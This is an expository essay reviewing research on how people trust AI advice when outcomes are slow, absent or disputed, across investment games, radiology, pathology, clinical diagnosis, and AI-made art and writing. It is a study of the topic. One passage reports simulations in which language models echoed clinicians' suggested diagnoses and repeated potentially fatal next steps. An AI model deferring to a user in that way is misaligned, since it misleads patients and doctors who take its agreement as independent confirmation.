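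People's trust in an AI can depend on the order of its right and wrong answers as well as their number. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI check 14 images for security threats or for content harmful to children. For most of them, the AI made one mistake, flagging a harmless image either first, last or somewhere in between. Their trust afterwards depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that a designer could make a system seem more reliable than it is by arranging its outputs to end on a success.

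Earlier findings conflict on whether a system's early or late performance affects trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which a robot lost more trust by failing at the end of a task, and another in which severe mistakes did the most damage at the beginning. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite work in which people relied on an AI more if its first suggestion was correct. One possible reason for the conflict is that the researchers measured different things. A rating given straight after the last answer may mostly reflect a fresh memory, whereas an early success or failure can change how a user treats all the advice that follows. Timing can have these effects only if people notice the mistake. Participants in Freel and colleagues' experiment could notice it without being told, because they could see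 that the image was harmless.

### Late results and misplaced blame

Until results arrive, a user is in the same position as someone who will never get any. If she takes an AI's investment advice once a week and judges each decision after a year, she will act on its advice 52 times before she learns how the first decision turned out. When the results arrive, she still has to work out what caused them.

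The experiment by Parakh and Feigh illustrates the second problem. They had people play six rounds of a naval battle game, each lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decided how many of her five aircraft to send to attack the enemy's carrier and how many to keep to defend her own. One AI advised her on attack and another on defence. The score at the end of each round reflected all her decisions together, good and bad.

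Players did best when they sent up their defending aircraft late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending them up in a batch as soon as the enemy arrived, so a player who lost after following this advice needed to change her defence. Many players instead kept the same defence and delayed their attack in the next round, although the timing of the attack mattered less. They did this much more often after a bad round than after a good one. Parakh and Feigh describe this as misplaced blame, because the players changed the part of their play that the attack adviser covered when most of the problem was in their defence.

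The evidence that delay was responsible is weak. Parakh and Feigh analysed only 26 players and had no comparison group that got immediate feedback on each decision. The players could also see a running score, so they had some feedback before the end of the game. They may have misplaced the blame because they had two advisers, little time and a complicated game, in which case faster feedback might not have helped. The researchers identified the best strategy by its association with the highest scores in these games, but did not prove that it was best. They also did not analyse what players said about their reasons.

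The experiment shows that people can respond to an objective result by changing the wrong thing. A longer delay would probably make this more likely, because more decisions and outside events would come between the advice and the result. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and is unhappy two years later could blame the chatbot, the job market, her manager or her own choices. If she blames the wrong one, she may keep trusting bad advice or give up on good advice, while believing she has learned from experience.

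### Questions that have answers

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, so an adviser could be right or wrong. One box contained more dots, and each couple either wanted a second date or didn't. The students in Experiment 2 received a full list of correct answers after the study. The researchers withheld the results, so they tested what people do when feedback is missing rather than when informed people disagree about the answer.

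This difference affects how much each substitute for feedback can help. Agreement is a clue to accuracy only if the adviser's answers can be right or wrong, because otherwise it has no accuracy (b in the equation above). If a chatbot and a poet agree on which of her stanzas is best, she learns that it shares her taste or is flattering her. She might want a reader who shares her taste, but that does not make the chatbot right. She can still catch factual mistakes, such as a misquoted line or a sonnet with the wrong number of lines. These give her some reason to doubt that it read the poem carefully, but much less reason to reject its opinion of the poem's quality.

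People may also defer less when they think there is no correct answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that their participants were easy to persuade partly because the questions were factual and nobody felt strongly about them, and they doubt that the results extend to politics and ethics. A student who is unsure about a physics problem knows that somebody has the answer, and a fluent adviser may well have it, but a poet has no such reason to think that a chatbot knows better than she does whether her poem is good.

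## Medicine, where outcomes are slow and doctors disagree

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but how long doctors wait to learn it varies widely. A radiologist who sends a woman with a suspicious lump for a biopsy usually gets the result within days. If she misses a tumour on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), she may find out two years later or not at all. If she estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, no later test will show whether she was right, and another radiologist may give a different figure.

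### Biopsies that pathologists read differently

A pathologist has to interpret the tissue from a breast lump biopsy, though doctors usually treat the result as definitive. In a study between 2011 and 2014, 115 American pathologists each examined slides from 60 breast biopsies, and researchers compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three leading specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96% of the invasive cancers and 84% of the cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. On atypia, a category of unusual cells that raises a woman's risk of later cancer, they agreed only 48% of the time. They gave a less serious diagnosis than the panel in 35% of these readings and a more serious one in 17%.

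Working separately, the specialists on the panel also disagreed with each other on 25% of the 240 cases, which they then settled by discussion. Disagreement is probably less common in everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases and each pathologist saw only one slide per case.

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel on 75% of readings. If one of these pathologists supplied the reference standard, an AI that matched the panel perfectly would therefore appear wrong a quarter of the time, and about half the time on biopsies that the panel classed as atypia. A doctor who compares an AI's suggestions with her hospital's pathology reports will get much clearer feedback about invasive cancer than about atypia.

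### AI tools scored against experts' opinions

Some AI tools have scores that are not based on biopsies. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools for radiology. The managers, who were radiologists themselves, started with the developers' published scores. These were mostly AUCs, and an AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reported score was 0.989 for the bone age tool and 0.93 for the mammogram tool, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists' own.

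All five tools fell short of expectations when the hospital tried them out. As the managers looked for the reason, they began to question the answers against which everyone had scored the tools:

| Tool | Developers' reference standard | Hospital's reference standard | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three radiologists' estimates | Average of two radiologists' estimates | Explore further |
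| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | Outlines drawn by experts and approved by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist's outlines | Explore further |
| Urgent cases among chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Agreed diagnosis of two radiologists | Explore further |
| Cancer on mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mainly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |
| Cancer on ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mainly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |

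For bone age and brain tumours, the managers were unlikely to find a better standard, because radiologists use several methods that give different answers. For the two breast cancer tools, a better standard existed, but biopsies and long follow-up are expensive and often hard to obtain. The hospital therefore tested these tools largely against a weaker standard than their developers had used. The trials could not show that the tools were bad, because when a tool disagreed with the radiologist, the radiologist may have been the one who was wrong. One manager said this had often happened with the mammogram tool.

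The hospital pressed ahead with the other three tools, although one would expect it to have made the most progress with the breast cancer tools if reliance depended mainly on objective results. The managers thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so its mistakes seemed less dangerous. This was one hospital with five early tools, but its managers evidently cared about how poor the existing method was and how much harm a mistake could do, as well as about proof of accuracy.

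### Waiting for the missed cancers

A Swedish trial called MASAI has provided the kind of evidence those managers lacked, though it took years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk, used that estimate to send her mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

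Doctors can soon confirm the cancers that screening finds, but they discover the ones it misses later, mostly as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round. The trial's main question was whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had to follow the women for two years to answer it.

In 2023 Lång and colleagues published results for the first 80,000 or so women. Screening found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44.3%. This was good evidence that the new procedure did not find fewer cancers, but nobody yet knew how many it had missed. The 41 extra detections were also hard to interpret, because 22 were in situ and some in situ cancers would never harm the patient. A later analysis put the increase in detection at 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported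 mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The data are compatible with a true ratio from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

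AI-supported screening did have higher sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Given the number of interval cancers, these rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives if they were going to become dangerous later, but would only lead to unnecessary treatment if they were not. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities, so even when an outcome is objective, doctors may have to wait much longer for an answer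 to the question they care about most.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported screening before the final result came out. They had some reason to start early, because earlier results had shown no sign of harm and radiologists were scarce.

### What one radiologist learns

MASAI tested a whole procedure, including the rule for assigning one or two readers, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular radiologist relied too much on the AI. Even with 100,000 women, the trial also doesn't give a radiologist the kind of repeated practice that teaches a chess player about her engine.

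Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year with AI support. At the rates in the trial, about 75 of the women will return for further tests that find no cancer, and she can learn about these false alarms within weeks. Further tests will find cancer in about 32 others. Only about eight women will develop interval cancers over the following two years, and some of those tumours will not have been visible on the mammograms.

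The radiologist finds out whether nearly every alarm was correct, but for most reassuring readings she learns nothing until the next screening. She is much like Hogarth's personnel manager, who never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. If she relies on her own experience, she will see many cases where the AI marked harmless spots and very few where it missed tumours. She could become too sceptical of its warnings while still trusting its reassurances too much.

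### Doctors who gain little from good advice

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether doctors more often rely on AI too much or too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own readings. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions and their own readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same images and tended to be wrong on the same cases.

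An early trial with a language model found a similar lack of benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to work through written cases with or without access to the model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases and scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had it could have done much better by copying its answers.

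The doctors may have appeared to under-rely on the model mainly because they didn't get the right answer from it, rather than because they rejected that answer. The researchers wrote the instructions when they tested the model alone, but the doctors had to write their own. The model, GPT-4, is also several generations old.

### Doctors who follow bad advice

The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

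Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

The same numbers also contain a less obvious failure. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time. To see which failure matters more, let p be the chance that the AI is right, r the chance that the doctor ends up right when it is, and c the chance that she ends up right when it isn't. Then

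doctor's accuracy with the AI = p × r + (1 − p) × c

The AI was right on 70% of the 40 later mammograms. Given how often the inexperienced radiologists followed good and bad suggestions, they would have been right about 62% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They would have lost about 24 percentage points by failing to correct bad suggestions and 14 by overriding good ones. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and they had treated it the same way, they would have lost only 4 points to bad suggestions but 19 by overriding good ones, so the same habits would have looked too distrustful instead of too trusting.

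A doctor improves on the AI only if the errors she corrects outnumber the good suggestions she spoils, which requires

(1 − p) × c > p × (1 − r)

At the rates in this experiment, very experienced radiologists would improve on any system that was right less than about 72% of the time. For inexperienced ones, the limit is about 49%. In practice, r and c would probably change with the quality of the system, since doctors who rarely saw a mistake might check less carefully. But the inequality helps explain a suggestion in a JAMA essay, reported by Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms the two working together.

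### The newest trials with faulty advice

Recent trials of language models have inserted mistakes into their advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal recommendations, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

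The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the flawed recommendations didn't affect reasoning scores on those cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points.

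NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors used the model, although they didn't have to. So their training did not prevent them from seeking out advice that misled them. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that does address this question. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy below its usual level.

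Experimenters have to include many errors to learn how doctors respond to them, but a doctor who saw a system fail in half her cases would normally stop using it. These trials are therefore better evidence of what happens when an AI is wrong than of how often it misleads doctors in practice. Most of them also used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. That study instead tested an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also found a sign of over-reliance.

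Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA from those of doctors who did not, and the notes should have differed more if doctors had copied its assessments. The researchers also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take these results as evidence that the doctors kept their own judgement. But the results would look the same if the doctors had ignored useful suggestions, and comparing notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a bad one.

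### An AI that repeats the doctor's opinion

A doctor who will not learn the outcome for months may be somewhat reassured if the AI agrees with her. Agreement can be a useful clue that she is right, as it was in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments with boxes of dots, but it is much weaker evidence if the AI has adopted her opinion.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians' input affects AI recommendations, using simulations with 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first diagnosed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The models shared at least three possible diagnoses with an expert clinician in 65.8% of simulations when working alone, and in 93.5%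 after seeing the expert's list.

An expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis, made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis in their own lists, though some of them may only have been copying. A list without the correct diagnosis made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggested next steps that clinicians judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

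If there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, as in the dots experiment, they will agree on 62% of cases, provided their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they will be right 90% of the time. If the AI instead adopts the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases and judges the rest independently, they will agree on 81% of cases but be right in only 78% of those. The AI will confirm the doctor's diagnosis more often, but its agreement will be weaker evidence that she is right.

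She can avoid this by asking for the AI's opinion before giving her own, but the AI's opinion may then shape hers, as apparently happened to the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

### Learning how the advice turned out

None of these trials tested whether doctors rely on AI more wisely after they learn how its advice turned out. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes closest. In it, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged three other language models' judgements to get these ratings.

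Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They saw both kinds of cue, so the trial cannot show which one helped. It does show that information about accuracy can improve doctors' decisions even when no outcome is available. But the cues came before the decision, so doctors could use them to identify particular cases that needed care. With outcome feedback, which comes afterwards, they would have to learn to recognise such cases themselves.

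Whether it would do so is uncertain. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, feedback increased people's reliance on an AI much more clearly than it improved their predictions. Doctors know far more about their patients than those participants knew about the couples, so they might learn better from their mistakes. But they get many fewer results, and for some diagnoses the result is another doctor's opinion.

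### When the AI and the doctor disagree in front of the patient

Patients have even less evidence to judge by than their doctors. The woman with the pain in her side may hear one explanation from her chatbot and another from her doctor, and she has to decide what to do before anyone knows which is right. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment that put people in a similar position. Participants consulted a simulated doctor, Dr. Alex, and an AI chatbot agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation.

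Agreement made participants more confident in the recommendation. Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans. These effects appeared only when participants saw Dr. Alex as humanlike. Dr. Alex was an AI simulation, so people might react differently to a doctor they had known for years.

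Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because if a doctor and a chatbot are equally accurate on a question with two possible answers, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. The disagreement gives the woman good reason to ask for another test or a second opinion, but little reason to think her doctor is lazy. The experiment measured only what people thought, so it does not show whether patients in her position would follow the doctor, follow the chatbot or seek further advice.

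If the chatbot agrees with the doctor, the patient should find out whether it had the doctor's diagnosis when it answered. Patients often type in what their doctor said and ask whether it sounds right. If patients' accounts influence the chatbot as easily as clinicians' lists influenced the models in the simulations, its agreement will add little to the doctor's opinion.

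## Art and writing, where there is no agreed standard

No later event can settle a disagreement about a poem's merit, whereas a patient's later health may show which pathologist was right about a biopsy. Researchers who study AI art and writing have therefore mostly asked people for their opinions. Their experiments measure three things: whether people can tell AI work from human work, which they prefer when they don't know the source, and how labeling the source changes their judgment. News reports often conflate these, but the same reader may fail to recognize an AI poem, enjoy it more than a human one, and still rate it lower after learning that AI wrote it.

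### Spotting AI work

Whether a person or an AI made a work is a matter of fact, so experimenters can score people's guesses. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Chaucer or Sylvia Plath, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in that poet's style. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

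Training seems to help people little in telling AI work from human work. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates judged six poems each. They thought a human had written 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI ones. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (2026) reports that listeners with at least three years of conservatory training did no better than chance at identifying AI music. People do somewhat better with pictures. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, and the median participant got 60% right.

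In *Bot or not* (2026), Sears and Weisberg had participants read two short stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and guess which was which. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report, 905 people took part in two such experiments, and about 40% guessed correctly in one and 52% in the other.

A score of 40% suggests that people noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) offers a likely reason. Its participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, yet they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Those who were given the right answers as they went along partly corrected this assumption. Quick, objective feedback therefore taught them something about who had written a text, as the first view predicts, but nothing about which text was better.

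Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to establish even whether a person or an AI wrote a story. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection tool supported the accusation, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that some writers have lost publishing deals after similar accusations.

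### What readers prefer when they don't know the source

In their second experiment, Porter and Machery had 696 new participants rate ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They randomly told participants that all the poems were human-written, that all were AI-generated, or nothing about the source. Participants who were told nothing preferred the AI poems, according to Nature Asia's summary. Across all three groups, the AI poems scored about 1.05 points higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale.

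Porter and Machery suggest that casual readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticises the poems themselves in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both could be right, because a casual reader may enjoy a simple imitation of T. S. Eliot more than a difficult original, while a critic finds the same imitation trite. Testing more casual readers would not settle whose response should count.

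The most careful comparison of expert and general readers is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for creative writers, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on that author's complete works. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgements.

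The paper gives the results as odds ratios. For the prompted models, the experts' odds ratio on writing quality was 0.13, which sounds as if they chose the human passage eight times as often. But each pair contained one human and one AI passage, so if p is the share of comparisons that the AI won,

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 0.13 then means that the AI passage won about 27% of the time. The same conversion reproduces the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned model. These are the shares of comparisons in which readers thought the AI passage was better written:

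| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted AI models** | about 27% | about 57% |
| **Fine-tuned ChatGPT** | 58% | 70% |

Experts and general readers disagreed about whether humans or AI models wrote better when the models were given only instructions. After ChatGPT was trained on an author's books, both groups preferred its writing, though experts preferred it by a smaller margin.

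Readers may still guess the source of a passage when it is hidden. The more likely a commercial detection program rated a passage to be machine-written, the less the experts liked it. They may have marked passages down because they recognised AI prose, or they may have disliked its typical features, such as clichés. The program flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers did not mark down passages that the program rated as likely to be machine-written. All the passages were short, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would prefer a novel written by AI.

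### How far expert readers agree

If trained readers nearly always agreed with each other, a writer could treat their verdict much as a doctor treats a panel's diagnosis. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. In the comparisons with prompted AI, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two MFA-trained readers would choose the same passage about 70% of the time, and two general readers about 54%. With the fine-tuned passages, kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.12 among the general readers, or about 84% and 56% agreement.

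The experts clearly shared some standard, but this doesn't prove it was the right one. They had studied at leading American writing programmes, where they may have learned to value the same things. They had also written the human passages, though none of them judged their own. General readers might disagree with each other because they cannot recognise good writing or because they want different things from it, and kappa is low in either case.

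Agreement also depends on the kind of writing. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, four ear, nose and throat specialists and four lawyers rated ten statements from applicants for medical training. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between raters, was 0.66, which is usually considered moderate. This figure is very rough because there were so few essays and judges. Application essays have a narrower purpose than fiction, since they must persuade a committee to offer an interview.

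### What a label changes

Label experiments vary only what people believe about a work's source. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six of them, with 2,965 participants. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labeled as AI-made and half as human-made. The same images got lower ratings when labeled as AI-made (d = 0.51). The effect was largest for how expensive an image seemed (0.57) and how much skill it showed (0.48), and smaller for how much people liked it (0.25).

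The second experiment showed labelled and unlabelled images to different groups, so nobody compared an "AI" image directly with a "human" one. People still thought the AI-labelled images were cheaper and less skilful than unlabelled ones, but many of the other differences disappeared. In later experiments, people found the same human-labelled painting more creative when they saw it after an "AI" painting than after another "human" one. So part of the effect comes from the comparison. A visitor to an exhibition of both kinds of work may respond more strongly to the labels than someone who sees a single picture online.

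De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), also found that believing AI made a picture had small negative effects on how people perceived it and felt about it, and a moderate negative effect on judgements about its meaning. Results varied considerably between studies. The search covered experiments published from January 2017 to September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, so many participants were judging AI art when it was still new.

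Estimates of how AI disclosure affects ratings of writing have changed as the evidence has grown. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. Their final paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people and finds that disclosing AI use consistently lowers ratings, even when AI only helped a human author. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

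A small experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human name, an AI's name or no name above it. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's. That drop of about 4% could be due to chance, so the result is consistent with either a small penalty or none. The researchers had excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they couldn't remember whose name they had seen, which suggests that some readers may barely notice a label.

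The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They estimated a typical writing time of 148 minutes for the supposed human and 6 minutes for the AI, and those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. "Bias" is therefore a slightly misleading word for label effects, because an AI label on a real work usually means that somebody spent less time on it, and a buyer may reasonably pay less for a picture that took seconds to make. It is harder to say whether effort should affect how beautiful the picture seems.

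Most label experiments keep the true source constant, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, so they cannot compare the effect of the label with the effect of the work itself. Porter and Machery varied both the label and the source. Telling people that a poem was written by AI rather than a human lowered its quality rating by about 0.81 points, but the AI poems were rated 1.05 points higher than the famous poets' poems. If the two effects add up, the AI poems would still have scored slightly higher if every poem had been labeled correctly.

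In an experiment with six stories, Sears and Weisberg found that readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher than the human ones, but also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, regardless of who wrote them. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* quotes them as saying that people prefer AI stories "while believing that these stories are worse".

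### Giving humans the credit

People can keep that belief because they often credit humans with the AI work they enjoy. In the picture test, participants chose a favourite after judging all 50 pictures. They thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and pictures, Chen and colleagues found that participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

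People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may treat their enjoyment as evidence that a person did. The poetry data fit the second explanation somewhat better, because participants rated each poem before they guessed its author. For each extra point in the rating, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the author was human. However, they might have already suspected who wrote the poem while reading it, and this could have affected their rating.

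Assuming that a person made the pictures one likes makes it harder for good results to build trust in AI. A chess player knows when her engine found the winning move. But someone who enjoys an AI's picture and assumes that a painter made it has no reason to raise her opinion of AI, and the AI pictures she does recognise will tend to be those she likes less. She could enjoy hundreds of AI pictures and still think that AI cannot make good art.

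### Quick reactions and different audiences

Writers often get feedback quickly. A poet can post a poem online and see the first likes within minutes, although a magazine editor may take months to reply. In both cases the poet learns whether somebody approved of the poem, which may not be what the poet wants to know.

Suppose a writer posts two versions of a piece, her own and a chatbot's rewrite, and asks readers to choose. If they respond as readers did to prompted AI in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 57% of general readers will choose the chatbot's version, compared with 27% of readers with MFAs. She will learn to rely on the chatbot if she asks general readers and to ignore it if she asks readers with MFAs. Either lesson may be correct if she wants to please that audience, but she can't learn from either which audience to write for.

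The poet may also read too much into a few replies. With 57% support among general readers, she would need to ask about 200 of them to distinguish the result clearly from an even split. The experts' preference is stronger, so about 20 experts would be enough, but few poets have that many to ask.

Readers may react to who or what wrote a text as well as to the words. If a writer mentions that a chatbot produced one version, that version may lose support. If she doesn't, some readers may suspect AI anyway. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines such suspicions in Amazon reviews, where readers usually have no reliable way to check who wrote a book. A bad review may therefore reflect the reviewer's beliefs about the author more than the quality of the prose.

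Some writers have an objective test because their goal is measurable. A company that wants people to click on an advertisement can show two versions to random groups and count the clicks. The result doesn't depend on whether the company's copywriters like the winning version. A novelist who only wants to sell books can use sales figures, though reviews, price and luck also affect sales.

### How people use AI for writing

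People who mark down AI stories may still use AI to write their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite usage reports from Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that people mainly use AI for writing, but the OpenAI data support a narrower claim. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing made up about 40% of work-related messages from personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025. Writing's share of all messages had fallen from 36% to 24% in a year, while the share asking for information had grown from 14% to 24%.

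About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Requests for fiction were only 1.4% of all messages. People asked for help with emails, reports and other practical writing much more often than they asked for creative work. These figures count requests, so they don't show what users did with the answers.

Experiments that record people's keystrokes show how much writers rely on AI, and the results depend heavily on the software. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When writers asked for suggestions, they accepted one about 72% of the time, but they still wrote nearly three quarters of the final text themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied 118 people in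 India and the United States whose software offered suggestions as they typed. The Indian participants kept about 25% of the suggestions and the Americans about 19%.

The first group probably accepted more because they had asked for help and could choose among several suggestions, so the gap between the two acceptance rates mostly reflects those conditions rather than trust. The Indian participants also more often edited the suggestions they kept, but their essays still became more like the Americans'. Editing an AI's words may therefore remove less of its influence than a writer expects.

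### Suggestions that change opinions

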